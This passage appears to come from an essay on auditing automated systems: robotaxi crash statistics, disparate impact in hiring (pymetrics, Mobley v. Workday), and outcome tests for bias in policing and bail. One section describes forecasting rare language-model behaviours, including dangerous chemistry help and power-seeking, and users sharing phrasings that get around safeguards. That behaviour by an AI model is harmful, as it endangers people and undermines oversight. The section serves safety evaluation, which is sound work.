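A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single comparison. With five kinds of road user, there are ten pairs to compare. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The comparisons overlap, so the real figure is somewhat lower. Someone who reports only the most striking pair has a good chance of describing noise.

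The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten pairs, each has to pass at 0.5%, and the number of events needed to detect a twofold difference rises from 33 per group to about 55. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences an analyst reports, so it is better suited to an initial search than to a final conclusion. Waymo's main reductions relative to human drivers are large enough that they would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction across all eleven of its crash types. The differences between road users are much smaller and aren't significant even without a correction.

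Looking repeatedly at growing data has a similar effect. When no difference exists, an analyst who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, and stops as soon as a difference appears, will still find one 14% of the time. With ten looks, the figure is 19%. Waymo has published at least nine sets of figures since September 2024, and the gap between cyclists and pedestrians was a factor of 2.0 in the December figures, 2.2 in March and 1.8 in June.

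Schneier's December 2025 blog post *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who compares Waymo's record to a medical trial that doctors end early because the treatment works so well. Trials can do this safely because they set their stopping rules beforehand. Under Pocock's rule, a trial with five planned looks at the data uses a significance threshold of about 1.6% at each one. The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires very strong evidence at the early looks, and its threshold is close to the ordinary 5% at the last. Newer "anytime-valid" intervals allow any number of looks but are wider.

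Waymo says that it publishes benchmarks in advance and tests an outcome once a power calculation suggests that the mileage is sufficient, which is a partial safeguard. But its page for December 2025 left out Atlanta because the results were "not yet statistically significant", and the city appeared in the next release, once they were. If results are published only when they are significant, they will exaggerate the differences on average. This hardly matters for judging the fleet's overall safety, since no reasonable correction would reverse a result of three serious crashes against 58, but it would matter a great deal for a claim that the fleet favours one group of road users over another.

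### Near misses and hard braking

Near misses are far more common than crashes, and traffic researchers can use *extreme value theory* to estimate how often crashes happen from data on near misses. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of water levels. Traffic researchers apply it to measures such as the time between a cyclist leaving a spot and a car reaching it. A gap of two seconds is harmless and half a second is alarming, while a gap of zero means a collision.

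The researchers collect every encounter with a gap below some threshold, such as one second. They then fit a curve to how quickly these encounters become rarer as the gap shrinks, and extend it to zero. If y is how far a gap falls short of the threshold, the standard curve (the generalised Pareto distribution) is:

share of near misses that fall short by at least y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly the tail dies out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

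Suppose an auditor records 100 near misses with cyclists in 10,000 miles, and σ is 0.1 seconds. A collision means falling short by the full second. With ξ at zero, one near miss in 22,000 would be a collision, or 0.45 collisions per million miles. With ξ at 0.1, the estimate is 9.8. With ξ at −0.1, the curve falls to zero exactly at the full second, so the estimate is zero. With only 100 near misses, the auditor can barely distinguish these three curves. A large fleet could record 10,000 near misses, which would narrow the range considerably, but nearly all of them would still be far from collisions.

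Songchitruksa and Tarko tested the approach in *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation* (2006) by estimating right-angle collisions at 12 intersections with traffic lights. The method used no crash data, but at seven intersections its estimate fell within the range consistent with historical crash records. That is encouraging, though the estimates were very uncertain because the observation periods were short.

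The method assumes that a collision is a more extreme near miss. This is plausible for human drivers who misjudge a gap. But a robotaxi may pass close to cyclists thousands of times under precise control, and then hit one that its sensors never detected. The close passes would not help predict that kind of collision.

Comparing victims also assumes that near misses turn into injuries at the same rate for each group, or at rates the auditor has measured. Because a cyclist can't stop within a step as a pedestrian can, the two groups could have the same number of half-second gaps but quite different numbers of injuries.

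Hard braking is easier to record because it requires only the car's own motion sensors, but it is less closely related to harm. Software that brakes sharply for every shadow that might be a pedestrian would produce many hard-braking events and perhaps very few collisions with pedestrians. An auditor who treated hard braking as a sign of danger could mistake this caution for recklessness.

Developers can also replay rare, severe crashes in simulation instead of waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method assumes that the simulated traffic behaves realistically, and replaying human crashes can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

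### Forecasting rare chatbot behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies extreme value theory to a problem like the one with the 3,000 harmless conversations. A test on a few thousand queries may turn up no dangerous answers, even though the same model will give some when it handles billions.

Researchers can use the method to estimate risk before a dangerous answer occurs. Models choose their words partly at random, so each query has some probability of producing the behaviour in question, which the paper calls its *elicitation probability*. This probability is close to zero for most queries, but researchers can estimate even tiny values by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce particular text. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 is a kind of near miss, because it almost always gets a safe answer but is much riskier than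 one with a probability of one in a billion.

This simplified example uses invented numbers. In a test of 1,000 queries, about 100 have an elicitation probability above one in a million, ten are above one in 100,000 and one is above one in 10,000. Queries become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in probability, which gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If the line continues, about one query in a million will have a 10% chance of producing the behaviour. The developer has never seen such a query, but should expect one a day at a million queries a day.

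The researchers checked forecasts of this kind against larger sets of queries. They could predict the emergence of several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power, at up to 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested. Forecasting from a few thousand test queries to billions of real ones would be a much longer extrapolation. The paper describes this as extending the same line only slightly further, but nobody can check it in advance because test sets of that size are too large to build.

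The forecasts assume that the tail keeps its shape and that future queries resemble those in the test. The second assumption is more likely to fail. If users discover a phrasing that gets around the model's safeguards and share it online, the riskiest queries can quickly become common, and forecasts fitted to earlier traffic won't account for them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests updating the forecasts as real queries arrive, which would reduce this problem. Another option is to search for inputs that trigger the behaviour. A search can find failures that haven't appeared in ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter them.

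Elicitation probabilities could also make it much easier to compare how a chatbot treats different people. A tester could send the same 1,000 medical questions twice, once as if from a doctor and once as if from a teenager, and compare the probability of a dangerous answer for each pair. Every question would contribute to the comparison, even if no dangerous answer appeared. A robotaxi auditor can't rerun an encounter on a San Francisco street with a cyclist in place of the pedestrian, so they have to wait for the 33 injuries in each group.

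## Disparate impact: gaps in who gets selected

Auditors of hiring software have far more events to count than auditors of robotaxis. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million job applications through Workday, a maker of personnel software, according to testimony cited in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). With so many applications, chance is rarely a good explanation for a gap between groups. Finding out what caused the gap is harder than ruling out chance. A rule has a *disparate impact* if it produces different outcomes for different groups without mentioning them, whether or not anyone intended this, and American employment law lets people challenge such a gap without first proving intent.

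### Griggs v. Duke Power

The doctrine comes from a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had employed Black workers only in its labour department, where every job paid less than the lowest-paid job elsewhere in the plant. It required a high-school diploma for the better departments, and added two aptitude tests on the day the Civil Rights Act took effect in 1965. Neither requirement mentioned race, but in the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. Employees who had joined before the requirements, and met neither, were doing the same jobs well.

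The lower courts had found no racial purpose behind the requirements. The Supreme Court left that finding alone and ruled against Duke Power anyway, because the Act covers the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives for them. In 1991, Congress wrote the resulting procedure into the statute. The applicants first show that a particular practice has a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the business as well with less impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt. (The federal law on age discrimination is easier on employers, who need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.)

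A court that finds disparate impact has therefore not found that anyone wanted the gap. The definition of effective values doesn't depend on intentions either, but the gap isn't enough to identify a system's effective values. A warehouse that hires everyone who can lift 25 kilograms, for example, will hire a smaller share of the women who apply than of the men, even though it treats a man and a woman of equal strength identically. The gap results from the importance the warehouse places on lifting, combined with a difference between the applicants, so selection rates alone can't show whether it applies a double standard.

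The last step of a disparate-impact case comes closer to measuring a weight, because it concerns what else the employer could have done. Suppose an employer could score the same test differently and hire 50 more Black applicants a year, and the people hired would do the job equally well. An employer who keeps the old scoring is acting as if the gap did not matter. If the new scoring would also cost $100,000 a year, refusing it shows only that the employer values closing the gap at less than $2,000 per additional Black applicant hired. The same inference applies to the car that does not move another 10 cm away from a cyclist, and it requires the same information about the alternatives.

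### The four-fifths rule and the standard-deviation test

Two measures are commonly used to decide whether a gap is large enough to matter. The *four-fifths rule*, from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, uses the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact.

The *standard-deviation test* asks how surprising the gap would be if the practice selected both groups at the same underlying rate. If s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups together, the gap in standard deviations is:

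z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

In 1977, the Supreme Court suggested that chance is a doubtful explanation for a difference of more than two or three standard deviations. Statisticians usually use a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations, which gives a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Impact ratio | Standard deviations | Four-fifths rule | Standard-deviation test |
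|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 | 2.1 | Fails | Fails |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 | Passes | Fails |
| 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Fails | Passes |

The measures give different results because the four-fifths rule is based on the size of the gap, while the standard-deviation test is based on the strength of the evidence that a gap exists. For a small employer, even a large gap may be due to chance. If a vendor has a million applicants in each group and selects half of them, a gap of 0.14 percentage points is enough to fail the standard-deviation test. Almost any real system would fail at that scale, so the test no longer separates trivial gaps from serious ones.

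A weakness of the four-fifths rule is that its result depends on the overall share of applicants selected. A tool that recommends 99% of one group and 96% of another passes with an impact ratio of 0.97, even though it rejects the second group at four times the rate of the first. A tool that recommends 3% and 2% fails, with a ratio of 0.67. A vendor could therefore improve its ratio by lowering the pass mark for everyone, without changing how the software ranks applicants.

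### Berkeley's admissions and Simpson's paradox

Both measures also depend on which decisions the analyst pools. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973, which the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues analysed in 1975. In the six largest departments combined, 44.5% of the men who applied got in, compared with 30.4% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.68. The figures for each department are quite different.

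| Department | Men who applied | Admitted | Women who applied | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. More than half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. More than nine in ten of the women applied to the other four, which rejected most of theirs. If each department had admitted women at the same rate as men, 555 women would have been admitted, compared with the 557 who actually were.

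A pattern that appears in combined data but vanishes or reverses within each part is called *Simpson's paradox*. At Berkeley, the departments made the admissions decisions, so the departmental figures are the right ones for judging how departments treated women. Only department A fails the four-fifths rule, and there men had the lower admission rate (an impact ratio of 0.75, with a difference of about four standard deviations). But somebody also decided how many places each department had. If the university had given fewer places to the subjects women preferred, the combined figures would be evidence about that decision.

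### A hiring tool that passed overall

Combining data can also hide gaps. pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games, had analysed its own results and found no racial differences that would prompt scrutiny under American law. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, examined the company's records for each job separately. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

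Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as planning ability, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell apart the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role and those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and recommended anyone above 0.5. On average, the models didn't recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count this as rejection, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and no hiring manager could read them all.

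They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if it failed both the four-fifths rule and the standard-deviation test. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false alarms and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications recommended overall | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
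| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Overall, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. It would have failed the standard-deviation test at about 40 standard deviations, but that test means little at this scale. However, 82 positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about 40,000 applications from Black applicants, 26% of all the applications they submitted. Asian applicants sent 115,000 applications, 15% of their total, to positions with adverse impact against them. If the tool had recommended both groups for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

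The extra 11,513 would have raised the overall rate for Black applicants to roughly 60%, slightly above the rate for white applicants, so the shortfall at a tenth of the positions was large enough to account for the whole overall gap. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains that if a model selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, the average can look balanced. She called this roughly the pattern they found. Few of the opposite gaps were large, though, since only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants. The overall average mostly hid serious gaps at some positions by combining them with small or no gaps at many others.

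Testing hundreds of positions is bound to turn up some gaps by chance, even after the correction. But the results for Hispanic applicants suggest that chance isn't the main explanation. There were slightly fewer Hispanic applicants than Black applicants, and the two groups appeared in a similar number of tests, so chance should have produced about as many false alarms for each. But adverse impact was 13 times as common for Black applicants as for Hispanic applicants.

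A more serious problem is that about 60% of applicants didn't state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their figures too low, because it leaves affected applicants uncounted and excludes some positions altogether. But if people who state their race play the games differently from people who don't, the figures could be too high or too low. Many of the applicants also lived outside the United States (the most common city was London), so American law is a benchmark here and wouldn't have applied to every case. The records end in 2022 and describe an older kind of tool, so the results may not apply to software that reads CVs.

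The study also can't show whether the gaps were justified. Bommasani and colleagues had no information on how well anyone would have done the job, or on whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller gap. They point out that adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation but doesn't by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

The findings show that a programmed value can differ from an effective one. pymetrics tried to remove group differences from every model, and outside researchers who inspected seven models confirmed that the company had constrained them during training. A constraint that holds for the people in the training data may not hold for later applicants. The games contained no names or CVs, so the gaps must have come from differences in how people played, from the employees each client chose as examples, or both.

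### One vendor, hundreds of models

pymetrics used 555 models in all. Since each had its own training examples, the company's software was a family of decision-makers and not a single fleet. But they all worked from much the same game results, which pymetrics kept and reused for 330 days. An applicant who did badly with one model was likely to do badly with others.

Bommasani and colleagues measured this by counting people whom the models rejected everywhere they applied. Among applicants to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than if each model had decided independently. For comparison, they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants with no success was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce.

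They also had pymetrics run 939 of its past applicants through 495 models. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. So the models' selection criteria overlapped but weren't identical. In a simulation where people applied to a wider but still plausible range of jobs, each person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

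New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year. The city's guidance allows a vendor to supply data from several employers, and its worked example seems to combine all of the data, so a tool with the same pattern as pymetrics' could pass the audit.

### American law since 2025

Federal agencies have largely stepped back from disparate-impact enforcement. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told them to give it a lower priority, as Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private lawsuits can continue, and several states have added rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI would have required "reasonable care" to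 prevent discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, shortly before it was due to take effect. Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using an automated tool as a defense against a discrimination claim, although the state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing. New York City's audit law has applied since 2023, but in December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective".

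### Mobley v. Workday

The leading private case is against Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools, and all of them turned him down. Workday denies discriminating and told HR Dive (2026), a trade news site, that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". Even if true, that would not defeat a disparate-impact claim, which concerns rules that ignore such characteristics. The court has rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, and no court has yet decided whether its tools have a disparate impact.

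In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet to work out which decisions Workday was responsible for. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and ignores everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. Workday would have taken part if, as Mobley alleged, its tools recommended some candidates and rejected others.

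On 16 May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's AI had not recommended. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) described the AI recommendation system as a "unified policy". The plaintiffs would have to show a significant disparate impact, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the impact. If there was one policy, they could use statistics to prove its net effect, even if the effect was weaker or absent at some employers. She cited a case about promotions at the retailer Costco, in which the company wanted the court to look at each region separately. The court preferred nationwide figures because the promotion practices came from top management.

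This early decision applied a low standard of proof. Mobley had to make substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position, and Workday could contest this later with evidence. The order also set aside differences in the applicants' qualifications, because being qualified isn't part of a disparate-impact claim at that stage.

The Stanford findings raise a problem for the decision to look at the net effect. If Workday's software resembled pymetrics', a single figure for all employers could hide large gaps at some of them, and Workday would look better than it should. The Berkeley problem is just as possible. Suppose one employer recommends 60% of applicants of every age and another recommends 20%. If three quarters of older applicants apply to the second employer and three quarters of younger ones to the first, the overall rates are 30% and 50%, and the impact ratio is 0.6,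 although neither employer treats age groups differently. An expert can avoid both errors by comparing older and younger applicants for the same job before combining the results.

### The missing applicant data

That comparison needs records of individual applicants, and the plaintiffs have had trouble getting them. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a law firm's account of the ruling, that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand, so the plaintiffs hadn't shown that it controlled them. Judge Lin then asked for reconsideration of whether Workday possessed the data anyway, because they are stored on its servers. In July, the court found that it didn't. According to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday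 Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, the customers keep the data in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from opening freely.

Judge Beeler also ruled that Workday could keep its own bias tests and their results secret. Attorney–client privilege protected them because the company's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice. She held that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias. But she ordered Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire its staff.

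### Do Workday's tools form one practice?

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring their claims as a full class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined by then. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026), which summarises both filings, lists the three features in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job advertisement, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job's requirements, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new opening. Workday argues that two companies built the features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000.

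Workday argues that the plaintiffs' statistical case has gaps too. It says their expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained don't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Judge Lin will hear both sides' motions on 9 March 2027.

The dispute resembles the question of what counts as a fleet. Three tools trained on different data are three decision-makers, and customers' settings can divide them further. If one employer sets Spotlight to require a recent degree and another doesn't, the same software may favour younger applicants only at the first. A court might still have good reasons to treat the tools as one practice, for instance if the same component disadvantages older applicants wherever employers switch it on. But an average over all the tools would not describe the weights of any one of them, just as an average over cars running two software versions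 would not describe either version.

Workday's filing also includes a comparison that could help separate the software's effect from the employers'. Of the employers mentioned in the plaintiffs' statements, 112 had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, and Workday says applicants report the same rejection or silence from both groups. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect. Most applications to any employer fail, so individual accounts would be much the same even if the features had lowered older applicants' chances by a quarter.

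Selection rates would be more informative, especially from employers that switched a feature on partway through the period. If the gap between older and younger applicants for similar jobs widened at those employers after the switch, and stayed the same at employers that never used the feature, the software would be the likely cause. An employer might also have changed its recruiting at the same time, so the comparison would need many employers that switched the feature on at different times. The plaintiffs would also need the applicants' ages, or a substitute such as graduation year, and most of those records belong to the employers. Some of the companies the plaintiffs subpoenaed have told them to ask Workday.

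## Outcome tests: from a gap to a double standard

Even if the plaintiffs obtained every applicant's age, a gap in Workday's recommendations wouldn't show whether the software holds older applicants to a higher standard. In 1957, the economist Gary Becker proposed checking for such double standards with an *outcome test*, which compares how a decision-maker's selections from each group turned out rather than how many people were selected.

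Suppose a bank approves a smaller share of Black applicants for loans than of white applicants. If it applies the same standard to both groups, the Black borrowers it approves should repay about as often as the white ones. If they repay more often, the bank has probably turned away Black applicants who were as creditworthy as some of the white applicants it accepted. For police searches, the test is reversed. If searches of one group find drugs or weapons less often, officers have probably been searching its members on weaker suspicion.

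The test is easy to apply because it needs no information about the people the bank rejected or the drivers the police let go. But it can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data.

### One threshold, different hit rates

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a simple example. Every white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and every Black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell these types apart, and they search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers. The outcome test would indicate a double standard against Black drivers, although the officers used the same 10% threshold for everyone.

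The *hit rate*, the share of searches that find something, is the average risk of everyone above the threshold. In this example nobody's risk is near the 10% threshold, so the officers could have set it at 2% or 45% and searched the same people. Average results can differ between groups even under one shared threshold, because the groups' risks are spread differently. Researchers call this problem *infra-marginality*.

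We can just as easily construct a case with the opposite error, in which officers search drivers from group A on much weaker suspicion than drivers from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Search threshold | 10% | 30% |
| Lower-risk suspects | 100 drivers at 20%, all searched | 100 drivers at 20%, none searched |
| Higher-risk suspects | 100 drivers at 60%, all searched | 100 drivers at 40%, all searched |
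| Contraband found | 80 in 200 searches | 40 in 100 searches |
| Hit rate | 40% | 40% |

Police search a driver with a 20% chance of carrying contraband if the driver is in group A, but not in group B. The hit rates are still equal because group A's other suspects are more likely to carry contraband than group B's, which offsets the extra searches of low-risk drivers.

### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues tried to estimate the thresholds themselves. In their model, an officer who stops a driver forms an estimate p of the chance that the driver has contraband. The officer searches if p is at or above a threshold t, which may depend on the driver's race and the police department, and the search then succeeds with probability p. The values of p for each race in each department follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that two numbers describe: its average and how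 tightly the values cluster. The model then implies:

search rate = share of stopped drivers with p ≥ t

hit rate = average p among drivers with p ≥ t

That leaves three unknowns (the average, the clustering and the threshold) and only two observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues show how much this matters with two imaginary groups. Officers search 71% of the first group and find contraband in 39% of those searches, while for the second group the figures are 64% and 44%. Thresholds of 30% for the first group and 35% for the second would produce these rates. With differently shaped risk curves, so would thresholds of 30% and 25%, in which case the second group faces the lower threshold.

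The test gets around this by using data from all departments together. It assumes that the average and the clustering each combine an effect of the driver's race, which is the same in every department, with an effect of the department, which is the same for every race. With 100 departments and four racial groups, that leaves 606 unknowns and 800 observed rates. The test also uses partial pooling, so estimates for departments with few stops depend more on the statewide pattern.

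The researchers applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops that the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina made between 2009 and 2014.

| Driver's race | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14% to 16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3% to 10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5% to 8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11% to 16% |

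The hit rates for white and Black drivers are only three points apart, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers is less than half the threshold for white drivers. Asian drivers have a lower hit rate than Black drivers but almost the same threshold as white drivers.

We can convert these thresholds into trade-off weights. An officer willing to search at a 15% chance of a find accepts about 5.7 fruitless searches for each successful one, or about 13 at a 7% chance. If a find is worth the same in both cases, the officers weighted the burden of a fruitless search on a Black driver about 43% as heavily as the same burden on a white driver.

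In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test give opposite results. Police there searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. By the outcome test, officers searched white drivers on weaker evidence. By the threshold test, they searched Black drivers on weaker evidence, with an estimated threshold of a 6% chance of finding contraband, compared with 9% for white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think the threshold test is probably right, partly because searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers as in stops of white drivers. Those searches succeed unusually often, which would raise the hit rate for Black drivers whatever the threshold.

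As in the statewide result, Black and Hispanic drivers faced lower thresholds than white drivers in every year, at every time of day and in every age group. When the researchers replaced race with the day of the week or the season, where they expected no real double standard, the thresholds differed only slightly.

The size of the gap is much less certain. Some searches, such as those after an arrest, legally require less suspicion or none. When the researchers counted only searches based on probable cause and excluded those probably prompted by a driver's probation status, the thresholds became 40% for white drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. With these thresholds, the weight of 43% would fall to about 13%. The data also don't record which offence the officer suspected. If officers more often suspected Black drivers of serious crimes, a lower threshold might not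 be a double standard.

### Requiring two tests to agree

Goel has since criticised the threshold test himself. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) argue that the test's results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine them. They propose a robust outcome test, which indicates discrimination against a group only if officers search its members more often and those searches turn up contraband less often.

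They proved that this combination gives the right direction if, as risk rises, one group's share of the people at that level of risk only ever rises or only ever falls. This condition usually fails when one group's risks are much more spread out than the other's. This happens in the second version of the example, with search rates of 71% and 64%, where both tests agree and both are wrong.

Gaebler and Goel checked the condition on data about loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions, and found that it held approximately in all four. They then simulated decisions with known thresholds. When the robust test was conclusive, it was nearly always correct, while the plain outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the decision-maker had favoured.

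They also applied both tests to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. The robust test indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The plain test indicated that about a third of the agencies had searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which would contradict most earlier research on policing.

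The robust test gains this reliability by being inconclusive in many cases. It would be inconclusive for Black drivers in Raleigh, because their search rate and hit rate were both higher. It would also miss the double standard in the table of groups A and B, where the hit rates are equal. And because it gives only a direction, it can't be used to estimate a trade-off weight.

### Judges of differing leniency

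Another approach is to measure outcomes only for people near the threshold. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. A strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants before trial, and 140 of them miss a court date or are arrested again. A lenient judge releases 800 of another 1,000, and 200 of them do the same. If the lenient judge released everyone the strict judge would have released plus 100 more, those 100 account for the 60 additional cases of misconduct. The misconduct rate at the margin is therefore 60%, while the average is 20% among everyone the strict judge released and 25% among everyone the lenient judge released.

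Comparing this marginal rate between groups avoids infra-marginality. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied 595,186 cases that 268 New York City judges handled between 2008 and 2013. The judges rotate through shifts, so which one a defendant gets is close to random. Among released defendants, the misconduct rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Under a plain outcome test, this gap would mean that the judges were more lenient towards Black defendants.

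The pattern reverses at the margin of release, where an estimated 65.1% of white defendants would miss court or get arrested, compared with 57.6% of Black defendants. The judges were therefore taking larger risks on white defendants. The difference has a standard error of 3.8 points, so its statistical significance is borderline.

These figures come from a model that lets judges differ in skill as well as leniency. The subtraction in the example assumes they differ only in leniency. If the lenient judge is also worse at spotting risky defendants, some of the 60 additional failures come from poor choices among the first 700.

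### Objections to the marginal test

*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) argues that even perfect knowledge of the marginal rates may not reveal bias, because judges may care about things other than misconduct. Suppose a judge accepts a 40% risk for defendants with small children and 20% for everyone else, regardless of race. If three quarters of the white defendants at the margin are parents of small children and only one quarter of the Black defendants are, the marginal misconduct rates will be 35% and 25%. The test would wrongly find racial bias. With other numbers, it could miss real bias or get its direction wrong.

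The problem remains even if parents are equally common in both groups overall, because their shares at the margin can still differ. The test is valid if predicted misconduct and race are the only things that affect a given judge's decisions. That is a strong assumption, because the judge has just met the defendant and may be reacting to other things.

This dispute is partly about what counts as bias. Suppose a judge is harsher on people charged with possessing crack than on those charged with possessing powder cocaine, although the charge doesn't predict misconduct. If more Black defendants face crack charges, Arnold and colleagues count this as racial bias, because the judge in effect holds Black defendants to a stricter standard. Canay and colleagues don't, because the judge would be just as harsh on a white defendant with the same charge. The first definition suits effective values better,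 because it depends on who faces the stricter standard, regardless of how that came about.

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, shows that a difference at the margin can rule out decisions based purely on accurate predictions of the outcome. But even a valid result doesn't reveal a motive, because the difference could come from hostility, a false stereotype or a systematic mistake.

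*Outcome Tests for Policies* (Lee, Pai and Vohra, 2021) raises a further objection that matters especially for software. It considers decision-makers who commit to a rule that people can learn and respond to, such as an algorithm for loans or for scanning CVs. Suppose applicants in one group would take a training course to clear a higher bar, and those in the other can't afford one. An employer that values both groups equally might still set different bars for them to encourage training, so a real double standard wouldn't show that it gave one group less weight. To correct for this, an auditor has to estimate how much each group would change its behaviour if the bar moved, which is difficult.

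### Selective labels

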